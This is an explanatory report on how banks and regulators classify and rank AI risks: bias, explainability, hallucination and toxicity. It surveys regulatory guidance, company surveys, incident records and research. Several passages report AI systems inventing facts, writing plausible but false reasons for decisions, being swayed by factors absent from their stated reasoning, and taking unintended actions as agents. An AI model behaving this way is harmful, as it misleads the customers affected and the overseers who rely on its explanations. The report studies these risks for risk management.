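By June, examiners were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

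On 11 September, the federal agencies also proposed new guidance on how banks manage risks from outside suppliers, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). In November they extended the deadline for comments. The outcome matters to any bank whose assistant runs on a model rented from another company.

The OCC (2026) went further on 4 November, when it published a framework for its examiners titled "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. The framework, written with AI assistance, applies mainly to generative and agentic AI because the April guidance already covers other AI. Its sixteen components include human oversight, testing, suppliers and banks' ability to recover from failures.

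The OCC advises that a bank may classify uses of AI by their possible consequences, the power they give the system and the degree of human oversight, instead of by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-following agent that can make payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This principle is better than the one behind the April guidance, which treats a loan-scoring model and a language model differently even when they do the same job.

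The framework also fills part of the gap on validation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some principles of model risk management may still be useful for these systems. Because outputs vary and outside developers keep updating the models, a bank may adjust how often and how independently it reviews them. Before deployment, it may also write down what a system should and should not do, which data it can use and when a person must step in. Testers could then check the assistant against that document as well as the price list.

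None of this binds banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess their own AI against the framework (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Prudent banks will still read it, because their examiners may use it.

According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

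The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. In its view, AI can "introduce, amplify or modify" risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. The wording resembles IBM's labels, but the OCC classifies each problem by its effect on the bank. An invented fee would be an operational failure, and possibly a compliance failure if it misled the customer. Biased lending and missing reasons for a refusal would mostly be compliance problems. Toxicity is harder to classify because an insult from the assistant would mainly damage the bank's reputation, and the OCC stopped examining banks for reputation risk in March 2025. An insult about a customer's nationality might still count as evidence of discrimination.

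### One set of guidelines in Singapore

By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed a single set of AI risk guidelines for consultation in November 2025. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including generative AI and agents. Each institution would keep one AI inventory and rate every use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it.

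The bank's two systems would rate differently on that scale. The loan-scoring model has a large impact and the bank relies on it heavily, but it is fairly simple. The assistant is far more complex, most of its answers have less impact, and the bank's reliance on it depends on whether staff check the replies. If a language model took over the loan scoring, it would rate highly on all three measures but fall outside the scope of the US guidance.

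MAS proposed controls for fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing and system changes, in proportion to each system's rating. The proposal names bias and explainability, which the US guidance doesn't include among its duties, while a bank would deal with hallucination mainly through testing. Singapore's approach also has a weakness, because guidelines broad enough to cover both a credit score and a chatbot can't specify how to test either one. Project MindForge, an industry consortium that MAS supports, has written a handbook to help institutions with the practical details.

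MAS guidelines are not law, but how well an institution follows them can affect the regulator's assessment of it. A bank in Singapore therefore has a stronger reason to comply than an American bank, which does not face criticism for failing to follow the US guidance.

### From named risks to controls

Banks that want more specific help can use the AI Governance Framework from FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software for the financial industry. The framework pairs a catalogue of risks with a catalogue of controls, and anyone can use or adapt it. It also refers to the categories in NIST's profile, as FINOS's *NIST AI 600-1* shows, so a bank that already uses NIST's terms can navigate it.

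Hallucination, bias and lack of explainability are separate risks in the framework, but one control can help with several of them. The bank could use acceptance testing, which checks a system against agreed criteria before release, to check the assistant's answers on fees and to compare its replies to customers who differ only in name. Keeping a fixed version of the developer's model prevents the results of both tests from going out of date when the developer changes the model.

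Other controls include collecting user feedback and having a second model judge the first one's answers. Feedback works better for insults than for invented fees, because a customer notices an insult at once but may believe a false fee. A second model can check thousands of replies cheaply, but it also makes mistakes, so staff need to review a sample of its judgments.

The framework also recommends that systems cite their sources. A link to the price list lets a customer check the fee, but only if she follows it, and Moffatt did not follow Air Canada's link. Citations help less with explainability, because they show which document should support an answer but not whether the model used it.

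## How firms rank the four risks, and what other evidence says

Most companies seem to deal with inaccuracy first, and it ranks far ahead of explainability and fairness in surveys. Model developers, incident records and expert panels each suggest a different order, partly because they measure different things.

### What companies report

For the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked organisations which AI risks they considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating. About 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment, and none were in China. Stanford HAI labels these results 2025 and compares them with a similar survey from the year before.

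| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Mitigating, 2024 | Mitigating, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 26% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 29% | 22% |

The survey's 15 options did not include toxicity. Someone worried about an abusive chatbot could have chosen "organizational reputation", which 37% considered relevant, but so could someone worried about any other harm to the company's reputation. "Inaccuracy" is also broader than hallucination, because it covers a wrong loan score as well as an invented fee. The survey can't show how companies rank the four risks, only that far more of them worry about inaccuracy in general than about fairness or explainability.

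Almost as many organisations were mitigating inaccuracy as considered it relevant, but for explainability the gap was 13 percentage points. One reason may be that a company can start to address inaccuracy by telling staff to check the AI's answers, whereas it can't make a rented model explainable. McKinsey names intellectual property and privacy as the risks with especially large gaps, but those gaps were smaller than the one for explainability, at 11 and 10 points.

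The falls for explainability and fairness may be partly chance. Researchers usually look for a change of about two standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference. If both surveys had drawn random samples of 500, the four-point falls in relevance would be less than one and a half standard errors, while the 14-point rise for inaccuracy would be almost five. The fall in the share mitigating fairness risks, from 29% to 22%, would be about two and a half, so it is harder to attribute to chance. Academic interest in both topics grew, however, with Stanford HAI counting 13% more papers on fairness and bias at six leading AI conferences in 2025, and 14% more on transparency and explainability.

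A company can call a risk relevant without considering it likely or serious. A lender has much more reason to choose fairness than a company that uses AI only to write software. If more of the companies surveyed now use AI for code and documents, the share choosing fairness could fall even if lenders are as concerned as before. The AI Index doesn't break these figures down by industry, so a bank can't see how other banks answered.

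McKinsey also runs a larger survey on AI in general. In *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. According to TechDefused's *AI has gone corporate but it's still not pulling its weight*, more than half had seen at least one negative consequence, most often inaccuracy, and explainability was among the risks companies did least to address.

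In the AI Index survey, by contrast, only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, the same as the year before. The question was different, though. Stanford HAI cites the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm to people, rights, property or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A wrong answer that an employee catches in time could be a negative consequence without being an incident. Stanford HAI also reports that half of the organisations with incidents had three to five, up from 30%, but only 40 organisations (8% of 500) had any.

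In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. They classed 92 respondents as "high performers", who credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and described its value as significant. High performers reported working on more risks than other respondents did, notably attacks on technical vulnerabilities and unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. This doesn't show that managing risk makes AI profitable, because high performers were also more than three times as likely to be using AI agents at scale in most business functions, and so had more to control. Respondents were again not given toxicity as an option.

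### What developers disclose

Developers often publish a model with a model card, a short document that describes its purpose and limits. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 14% had a section on risks or limitations, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive. Most were the site's unfilled template. That left 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, with substantive information about risk, and many of these repeated one another word for word.

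GPT-4o, a language model, sorted the risks into MIT's domains. Discrimination and toxicity came first with 44%, which comprised unfair discrimination (24%), toxic content (12%) and unequal performance across groups (8%). The paper also gives toxic content as 8% in one place, but with that figure the parts don't add up to 44%. System failures and limitations came next with 37%, and misinformation, which includes hallucination, had 10%. Lack of transparency or interpretability accounted for less than 1%.

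Developers therefore seem to rank bias first, while companies rank it much lower. The actual difference is smaller, because MIT splits what the surveys call inaccuracy across domains. Most of the system failures were cases of a model lacking capability or robustness, which includes errors in its output. Together with misinformation, these made up about 45% of the risks, roughly the same share as discrimination and toxicity. Copying may also affect the totals, because many newer models are adapted from older ones, and Rao and colleagues suspect that their developers reuse the original warnings.

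The near-absence of explainability is harder to dismiss. Developers may think a large model's opacity is too obvious to mention, or may regard explanations as the deployer's job. Either way, a bank that based its list of risks on model cards would probably leave explainability out.

Test results on these risks are also scarce. Stanford HAI compared the test results developers reported for seven models released in 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported results on tests of general ability, but few reported any on nine tests of safety and responsibility, which included BBQ for stereotypes, SimpleQA for factual accuracy and Toxic WildChat for toxicity. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine tests, and none of the nine measured explainability.

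Developers run their own tests, but a buyer can't compare results from different private tests. Part of the reason is that tests are hard to standardize. A fairness measure that suits a hiring tool, for example, may not suit a medical one. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, also fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. One major gap was information about what happens after a model goes into use.

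### Recorded incidents

The AI Incident Database added 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. Until 2022, it had added fewer than 100 a year. The OECD's monitor, which uses software to collect news reports in many languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Both totals would rise as more people used AI, even if the systems became no more dangerous.

Rao and colleagues also sorted the database's first 869 incidents, up to January 2025. Discrimination and toxicity accounted for 27%, system failures for 24% and misinformation for 13%. Lack of transparency was again below 1%. Deliberate misuse, mostly fraud and scams, made up over 22% of incidents but only 4% of the risks on developers' cards. A company that planned only for bias, explainability, hallucination and toxicity would have overlooked much of this.

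These shares depend heavily on what people notice. Volunteers submit reports and human editors check them, which makes the records more reliable but favours prominent cases and English-language media. A chatbot that praises Hitler in public is easy to report because anyone can take a screenshot. A biased scoring model might reject thousands of applicants before anyone compared rejection rates between groups, and would then probably count as one incident. A missing explanation rarely makes the news, since the rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved. The database is therefore good evidence that a kind of harm happens, but a low share in it is poor evidence that the harm is rare.

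### What experts expect

Experts can judge harms that no one has recorded. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI risk specialists to rate MIT's 24 risk subdomains in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk, the experts estimated the worldwide harm over the next five years, assuming companies and governments took no new measures against it.

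False or misleading information ranked fifth, with a mean severity of 3.44 out of 5. This category is close to hallucination because it covers falsehoods that AI generates or spreads inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation is a separate category. Discrimination, toxic content and lack of transparency all ranked lower. Experts most often named weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern, and none of these four risks was among the five they named most often.

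False information's fifth place is only a rough ranking. The three highest risks scored 3.49 each, just 0.05 more than false information. The experts rated only subjects they knew, and 71 of them claimed expertise in false information, compared with 163 in transparency. They gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

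The severity scale is also far too coarse for one company. It counts financial losses under $10,000 as "negligible", which would include Moffatt's C$650. It gives hate speech that affects thousands of people as an example of "minor" harm, the second of five levels, though a bank whose assistant produced such speech would face a serious crisis.

The experts' written comments are more useful to a bank than the ranking. One gave discrimination a 70% chance of causing substantial harm worldwide and a 30% chance of severe harm, because companies are rapidly adopting biased systems for credit, hiring and insurance. Another pointed out that bias leaves a bank "highly vulnerable", but the person refused the loan "extremely vulnerable". A bank that ranks risks only by its own losses will miss that difference. (Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence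 the results.)

| Risk | Companies calling it relevant | Share of risks on model cards | Share of recorded incidents | Experts' severity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 30% | 32% | Part of 27% | Below 5th |
| Lack of explainability | 36% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Below 5th |
| Hallucination | 74%, for all inaccuracy | 10%, for misinformation | 13%, for misinformation | 5th, for false information |
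| Toxicity | Not an option | 12% | Part of 27% | Below 5th |

Hallucination, or the closest category to it, ranks first among companies and experts but not among developers or in the incident records. Explainability ranks lowest in the two columns that depend on someone recording a problem.

### Priorities in health care

The order also changes from one industry to another. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated health care as highly vulnerable to discrimination, loss of privacy and overreliance on AI, which can lead to injury when someone acts on a hallucination. These ratings are opinions about health care's exposure to the risks, and don't measure what hospitals do about them.

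Stanford HAI describes a test called KaBLE, which uses 13,000 questions to check whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is known. Newer models answered 95% of questions correctly when another person held the false belief, but only 62.6% when the user held it. Confusing belief with fact matters particularly in medicine. If a patient wrongly believes that he is allergic to penicillin, an assistant that takes notes should record that he believes it, rather than record the allergy as a fact.

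A hospital might reasonably give explainability a lower priority than a bank does, because it can often follow up patients whom a diagnostic model classified as healthy and find out whether the model was right. A bank can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid a loan, and it owes them reasons for the refusal.

### Starting from the use

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025), by IBM researchers, proposes a way to work out which risks apply to a particular system based on its use. A model that occasionally gets a summary wrong may be fine for film reviews but dangerous for legal contracts, at the same error rate.

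They began with five risks from IBM's AI Risk Atlas, including hallucination and toxic output, and asked a panel of five AI risk researchers when each risk might arise. The panel came up with 14 conditions. One was that model input containing content created by people may include instructions that cause the model to generate falsehoods. The team then turned the conditions into plain questions, such as whether the input will contain content from people and whether the project will use generative AI. If both answers are yes, the method flags hallucination as a potential risk.

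Different people answer the questionnaires at different stages, because no one person knows everything about a system. The project's owner describes the problem, the users and the people affected. When the company chooses a model, a data scientist looks through the model's documentation for signs that the developer screened the training data. Once the use and the model are settled, a third questionnaire covers matters such as whether the licence allows that use. Reviewers then decide which flagged risks matter.

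Using the questions, the bank would list hallucination as a risk for the assistant, which is generative and reads whatever customers type, but not for the loan-scoring model. If the bank later replaced the loan-scoring model with a language model that read applicants' letters, its answers and its list of risks would change, even though the purpose was still to score loans. The bank could also reuse much of the work. If it used the assistant's model for a second purpose, such as drafting letters, it would need to reconsider the use but not restart its assessment of the model.

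The method may flag nearly every risk for the bank. Piorkowski and colleagues sensibly recommend flagging toxicity when the documentation doesn't mention it, since there is no evidence that the model is safe, but few developers publish such evidence. The five risks in the trial also included neither bias nor explainability, so the bank would have to write those questions itself. And the method doesn't cover how to prioritize risks, so the bank still needs a way to rank the ones it flags.

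### A worked risk register

Many organisations rank risks in a register, giving each one a score for likelihood and another for severity and multiplying the two. The idea resembles the international standard ISO 31000, which, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, advises putting risks in order of their likelihood-weighted impact. Suppose the bank uses these scales:

| Score | Chance of happening within a year | Yearly loss if it happens |
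|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under €10,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 4 | 50% to 90% | €1 million to €10 million |
| 5 | Over 90% | Over €10 million |

The scores below are invented, with likelihood first and severity second:

| Risk | Loan-scoring model | Customer-service assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Lack of explainability | 2 × 4 = 8 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
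| Toxicity | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Hallucination | 1 × 1 = 1 | 5 × 2 = 10 |

For the loan-scoring model, bias ranks first because a pattern of unfair refusals could lead to a large lawsuit. Explainability ranks second. The formula is simple, so the bank can usually give correct reasons, but a faulty template could put the wrong reason in thousands of letters. Toxicity and hallucination get the lowest possible score because the model only returns a number.

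For the assistant, the order is reversed. Hallucination ranks first because the assistant will almost certainly misstate some fees, at a cost of about €12,000 a year on the earlier figures. Toxicity is second, since an insult that reaches the newspapers is less likely but would cost more. Explainability is third because nobody can say exactly why the assistant gave a particular answer, but this seldom matters to customers asking simple questions, such as when the firm is open. Bias ranks last but is still a risk, because the assistant may give worse answers to customers who write in a dialect.

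The ranking can change without any change in the model. If the assistant also answers questions about mortgage withdrawal deadlines and gets them wrong equally often, the loss would be €6 million a year, based on the earlier figures. Severity would rise from 2 to 4, and the hallucination score would rise from 10 to 20.

### Where multiplied scores go wrong

The register is useful for comparing risks within one system, but comparing scores across systems can lead the bank to work on the wrong risk first. Hallucination in the assistant scores 10 and lack of explainability in the loan-scoring model scores 8, even though the second could have the larger expected loss. If the chance of sending out false reasons is 5% a year and the cost would be €5 million, the expected loss is €250,000 a year, more than twenty times the €12,000 from the assistant misstating fees.

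This happens because each step up the severity scale makes the loss ten times larger but adds only one to the score. Severity 4 is about a hundred times as bad as severity 2, but its score is only twice as high. A bank that has estimates in euros should multiply those instead, and keep the scores for a quick first sorting.

A single score also leaves out how unsure people are. Saeri and colleagues had each expert spread 100 percentage points across the five severity levels, and the bank could do the same. For hallucination, its staff might put 90% on a yearly loss of €12,000, 9% on €100,000 and 1% on €6 million, to cover the chance that the assistant starts answering mortgage questions by mistake. The expected loss is then about €80,000, and three-quarters of it comes from the 1% case. The most valuable control would therefore be a reliable block on mortgage questions, which the bank couldn't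 tell from a score of "5 × 2".

Some considerations don't belong in the multiplication. The bank owes a refused applicant true reasons even if giving false ones would cost it nothing. Its euro scale also counts only its own losses, not the harm to an applicant who may lose a home after being wrongly refused a mortgage. The bank could score harm to customers separately and act when either score is high. It should also consider what each risk would cost to reduce, which the Delphi study didn't cover. A modest risk with a cheap fix may deserve attention before a larger one that nobody knows how to fix.

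### When the assistant can act

AI agents are changing companies' priorities. The AI Index survey included "autonomous/unintended system actions" for the first time in 2025, and 44% of organisations considered them relevant, more than chose explainability or fairness. Only 29% were mitigating them, leaving a wider gap between relevance and mitigation than for explainability. McKinsey describes the change as one in which systems can do the wrong thing as well as say it.

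Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion were using AI agents at scale, up from 27% a year earlier. In a survey of 2,700 decision-makers for the software company SAS, 66% trusted agents and about three-quarters trusted generative AI, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026). Yet nearly 90% said agents played some part in their organisation's decisions.

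Suppose the bank lets its assistant charge fees as well as explain them. In the earlier example, misstated fees cost €1,000 a month because only a quarter of the 200 customers affected acted on the answer. If the assistant charges the wrong fee itself, all 200 lose €20 and the monthly loss is €4,000. The loss rises even though the model is just as accurate, because a mistake now costs customers money whether or not they believe it.

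The bank would need controls that its original assistant did not, such as a limit on how much the agent can move without staff approval and a way to reverse a transaction. It should also score the agent separately in its register, because a test of the assistant's answers won't show whether the agent charges the right account.

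## What the cases share and where they differ

The cases only partly support treating bias, lack of explainability, hallucination and toxicity as separate problems with separate fixes, as the bank's risk register does by giving each its own row. Each risk needs its own kind of evidence, but one faulty output can involve several of them, and a fix for one can make another worse.

### Five questions

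| | Bias | Lack of explainability | Hallucination | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can one output show the fault? | Rarely in a decision, often in a sentence | No | Yes, with a reference to check | Usually, with the conversation around it |
| What is the standard? | The treatment of another group | The true cause of the output | A source or the facts | A norm of speech |
| Who can repair it? | Both, though some repairs need the model's internals | Mostly whoever chooses the model | Both | Both |
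| What rate is tolerable? | A gap that the deployer can justify | No false reasons that the deployer knows of | Depends on the cost of an error | Almost none in a company's own replies |
| What legal claim may follow? | Discrimination | Breach of a duty to give reasons | Misrepresentation | No single claim |

Mobley could not prove bias from his own rejections, and CK could not tell from being refused how the credit agency had rated her. Moffatt could show that the chatbot was wrong using only its reply and the airline's policy page. A bank can learn about some misstated fees and most insults from complaints, but it has to look for biased decisions and false reasons itself, because the people affected rarely have the information to detect them.

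People also agree more on some standards than on others. The correct fee is the one in the contract. The cause of a refusal is also a matter of fact, though it may be impossible to establish for a large model. Judging bias requires first choosing between measures that can conflict, and people disagree about what counts as toxic.

Any deployer can rewrite an assistant's instructions, add a filter or supply current documents. Editing the activations that track race, as Karvonen and Marks did, requires access to the model's internals, and usually only the developer can train a model to guess less. Explainability is the hardest to fix later, because the bank largely determines it when it chooses between a simple scoring model and a large one. After that, it can do little more than rerun the model with different inputs.

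No single acceptable error rate would suit all four risks. An employer accused of bias can defend even a low selection-rate ratio if its tool predicts job performance. A bank can accept more hallucinated answers about fees than about mortgage deadlines. When explaining refusals, the bank owes true reasons to each applicant, so a low average error rate is no defence. On toxicity, the bank's own replies never need to contain an insult, though customers sometimes have to quote one.

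Discrimination and the reasons for refusing credit have their own statutes, while Moffatt relied on the general law of negligence. After Grok's posts, Turkish prosecutors used laws against insult, and the European Commission used a platform's duty to assess its risks.

The usual grouping, which pairs bias with explainability and hallucination with toxicity, fits the risks' visibility and legal history. The pairs change when the risks are grouped by how they are judged. Hallucinations and false explanations conflict with facts, whereas judgements of bias and toxicity depend partly on what people consider acceptable.

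### The output-freedom argument

In *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems*, Patro, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) attribute the split between old and new risks to how much freedom a general-purpose model has in what it can output. They argue that this freedom makes hallucination, toxicity and stereotyping possible, or makes them worse.

A system's degrees of freedom in output are the largest number of output values that can vary independently for a given input. A classifier that chooses one of *n* classes has *n* − 1, because the values for the other classes determine the last one. A model that can only approve or refuse a loan therefore has one. A model that predicts *n* separate numbers has *n*. A chatbot that follows a script has none, since the script fixes every reply.

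They do not calculate a figure for language models, whose freedom they describe as high and impossible to fix in advance. They also call the set of possible responses "usually uncountably infinite", but for text of limited length the set is finite, though enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible replies of 100 tokens.

As evidence, Patro and colleagues compare pairs of systems that do the same job. If someone asks which dataset a non-existent study used, a search engine returns nothing useful, while a language model may invent a dataset and a citation. A rule-based translator turns a gender-neutral Hungarian pronoun into "he/she", while one that learned from examples may write "he" for a doctor. A summariser that copies sentences can produce abusive text only if its source contains some. These examples illustrate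 the argument but don't test it, and Patro and colleagues ran no experiments.

The argument implies that any system that composes text can hallucinate, even if it does only one job. Captioning and summarising systems did invent details years before ChatGPT, so output freedom explains the history better than the label "general-purpose" does. The argument also implies that narrowing the output reduces the risk, which is why it helps to have ordinary software insert the fee into the assistant's reply.

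The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues derive for a model's errors also reflects the fact that a guess is less likely to be right when there are more possible wrong answers. The bound subtracts |V|/|E|, the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For a yes-or-no question this ratio is 1 and the bound doesn't guarantee any errors, but for a birthday it is 1/364, so nearly all of the bound remains.

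### What output freedom leaves unexplained

Counting degrees of freedom is a poor measure of the danger, which seems to depend on whether a system can compose a statement that nobody has approved. By the definition above, a search engine that selects from a billion documents has 999,999,999 degrees of freedom but can't invent a document, while a language model restricted to "yes" or "no" has only one and can still be wrong. A scripted chatbot can't compose new statements either, but it will still give false answers if an employee typed mistakes into its script.

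Models can hallucinate because they are free to write almost anything, but how often they do so depends heavily on their training and instructions. Leading models all have this freedom, yet they differ greatly in how often they guess.

The argument explains only part of bias. The fairness risks that Patro and colleagues compare are stereotypes, slanted wording and insults, which all concern what a system writes. But a model can also select people unequally when its decision is only yes or no, as Karvonen and Marks found with applicants. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used similar yes-or-no decisions about job candidates, along with decisions on loans and university admissions. It searched for factors that changed a model's decisions but seldom appeared in its written reasoning, and found some in hiring. A model influenced by such factors is both biased and badly explained, even though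 it chooses only between yes and no.

Explainability fits the argument least well. A complex credit model may return a single number that nobody can explain, because opacity depends on how the model gets from input to output, not on how many outputs it could give. Patro and colleagues respond that tools such as LIME and SHAP have produced faithful explanations of complex single-task models. This overstates the tools' reliability, because Slack and colleagues built a discriminatory classifier for which both gave misleading explanations.

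Free text adds a different problem because a model can write a convincing reason for its output that isn't the real one. Patro and colleagues attribute these unfaithful reasons mostly to the models' inconsistency, but a consistent model could give the same false reason every time. Lack of explainability thus includes both an old problem, opacity, and a newer one, fluent false reasons, and the two need different remedies.

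### A refusal letter with an invented reason

Suppose the bank's scoring model rejects an applicant because she is using 70% of her credit limit, but the language model drafting her letter writes that she was rejected because she had been in her job for only four months. The stated reason is false, so it is both a hallucination and a failed explanation.

The bank can catch a false reason in the letter only by checking it against the right record. If the letter gives the applicant's four months in her job as the reason but she has worked there for four years, her application form will show the error. If she did start four months ago, the letter will match the form even though the scoring model never used her employment. The bank can then find the error only by checking the record of how the model calculated her score.

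Whether an invented reason is also bias depends on the other letters. Suppose the bank refuses 8,000 applicants from one group and 2,000 from another in a year, and the language model invents reasons in 1% of letters to the first group and 4% of letters to the second. Each group receives 80 letters with false reasons. The overall rate is 1.6%, but refused applicants in the second group are four times as likely as those in the first to receive a false reason, and so to waste time correcting the wrong thing.

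A check for hallucinations alone could easily miss this bias. A representative sample of 500 letters would contain about eight invented reasons, four in each group. That is enough to show that the bank shouldn't trust the drafts, but it is weak evidence of bias, because even if both groups had the same error rate, at least four of the eight would fall in the smaller group about 6% of the time. To detect the bias, the bank would have to check more letters and, where the law allows it, record each applicant's group.

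False reasons can also hide discrimination in the decision itself. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega write in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that US refusal notices were meant partly to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. The notice no longer serves that purpose if a lender can give an innocuous reason when the real one was race.

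A letter can have none of these faults and still serve the applicant poorly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for US public housing with assets over the limit and a home it could live in, either of which disqualifies it. The language model Gemma-4-12B gave only the assets as the reason. That was true, but if the family reduced them and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

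Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on refusals under seven sets of rules, covering benefits and access to computer systems. Under six of the seven, when a refusal had several independent reasons, fixing only one almost never led to approval. In 92% to 99% of cases, the five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, named enough reasons for the person to succeed. Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in 23% to 70% of cases. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%.

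When Arunkumar V asked three AI judges whether the reasons stated in the letters were correct, they approved most explanations, and their ratings barely distinguished useful ones from useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge rated a useful explanation above a useless one about 97% of the time.

Even the proper tests of faithfulness can disagree. One standard test keeps only the stated reason and checks whether the outcome stays the same, while another removes the stated reason and checks whether the outcome changes. The explanation about the family's assets would pass the first test and fail the second, because the assets alone justify the refusal but removing them doesn't reverse it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test has to be justified by the setting.

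In one credit example, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit checks add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 of the 4 points to credit history and 2 to utilisation, so a letter with room for two reasons would name the missed payments and the credit checks. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If that figure was a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

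The safest remedy for the bank is to have the scoring software select the reasons and use the language model only to put them into words. Arunkumar V's results support this. When given every reason for a refusal, three open models wrote explanations that named enough of them in 95% of cases on average. Without the rules, the rate for a stronger model, Gemma-4-31B, fell from 97% to 58%, and on public housing from 100% to 15%. The decisions followed fixed rules rather than credit scores, so the percentages may not carry over to lending, but in both settings a language model's explanation is a guess if the model has no access to how the decision was made.

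### When one fix changes another risk

Improving a model in one respect can also harm it in another. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) describes how this can happen for every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty estimation. Only one of those ten pairs, fairness and explainability, involves two of the bank's four risks.

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), in *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, measured how fairness and explainability affect each other in models that classify people's gender from photographs. Training methods meant to improve fairness did so only for the most biased models. In all other cases they reduced fairness, explainability and robustness. Another method made the models more explainable and robust but less fair. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training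 images, improved explainability, robustness and accuracy with only minor losses in fairness and privacy. Conflicts between these goals also arise in predictive models, then, and their size depends on the method.

Early comparisons of language models also seemed to show a trade-off, but the following example is not strong evidence of one. In a 2024 study summarised by Stanford HAI, Cecchini and colleagues scored 11 models. GPT-4 had the highest scores for accuracy (0.67 out of 1) and robustness (0.91), but Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxicity (0.98). Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 for avoiding toxicity. Its developer may have put less work into preventing toxic output, in which case more work might have improved that score without making the model less robust. The models are also now outdated.

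Experiments that change a model and measure the effects are more informative. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) edited the internal activations of three small open models. Their attempts to reduce bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, yet changed hallucination rates unpredictably in two of the models. Successful attempts to reduce hallucination usually had few side effects, but some caused large swings in bias.

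Siu and colleagues also found that improving a model's score on BBQ, the stereotype test, could worsen its score on ToxiGen, which asks models whether they agree with toxic statements about groups. They count both as tests of bias, but another team could just as reasonably have put ToxiGen under toxicity and reported a conflict between bias and toxicity.

Attempts to reduce one stereotype can backfire even within the bias category. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) used a score from 0 to 100 that combines the quality of a model's language with its freedom from stereotypes. Methods aimed at racial bias lowered the score on race by 1.70 points on average and the score on professions by 3.20. Methods aimed at professions lowered the score on professions by 3.16 points, which the researchers call "catastrophic", a strong word for a drop of that size.

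Some conflicts appear avoidable. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that making models more accurate often made them less likely to refuse harmful requests, apparently because overlapping parts of the model handled both. Separating the two during further training preserved refusals without increasing hallucination.

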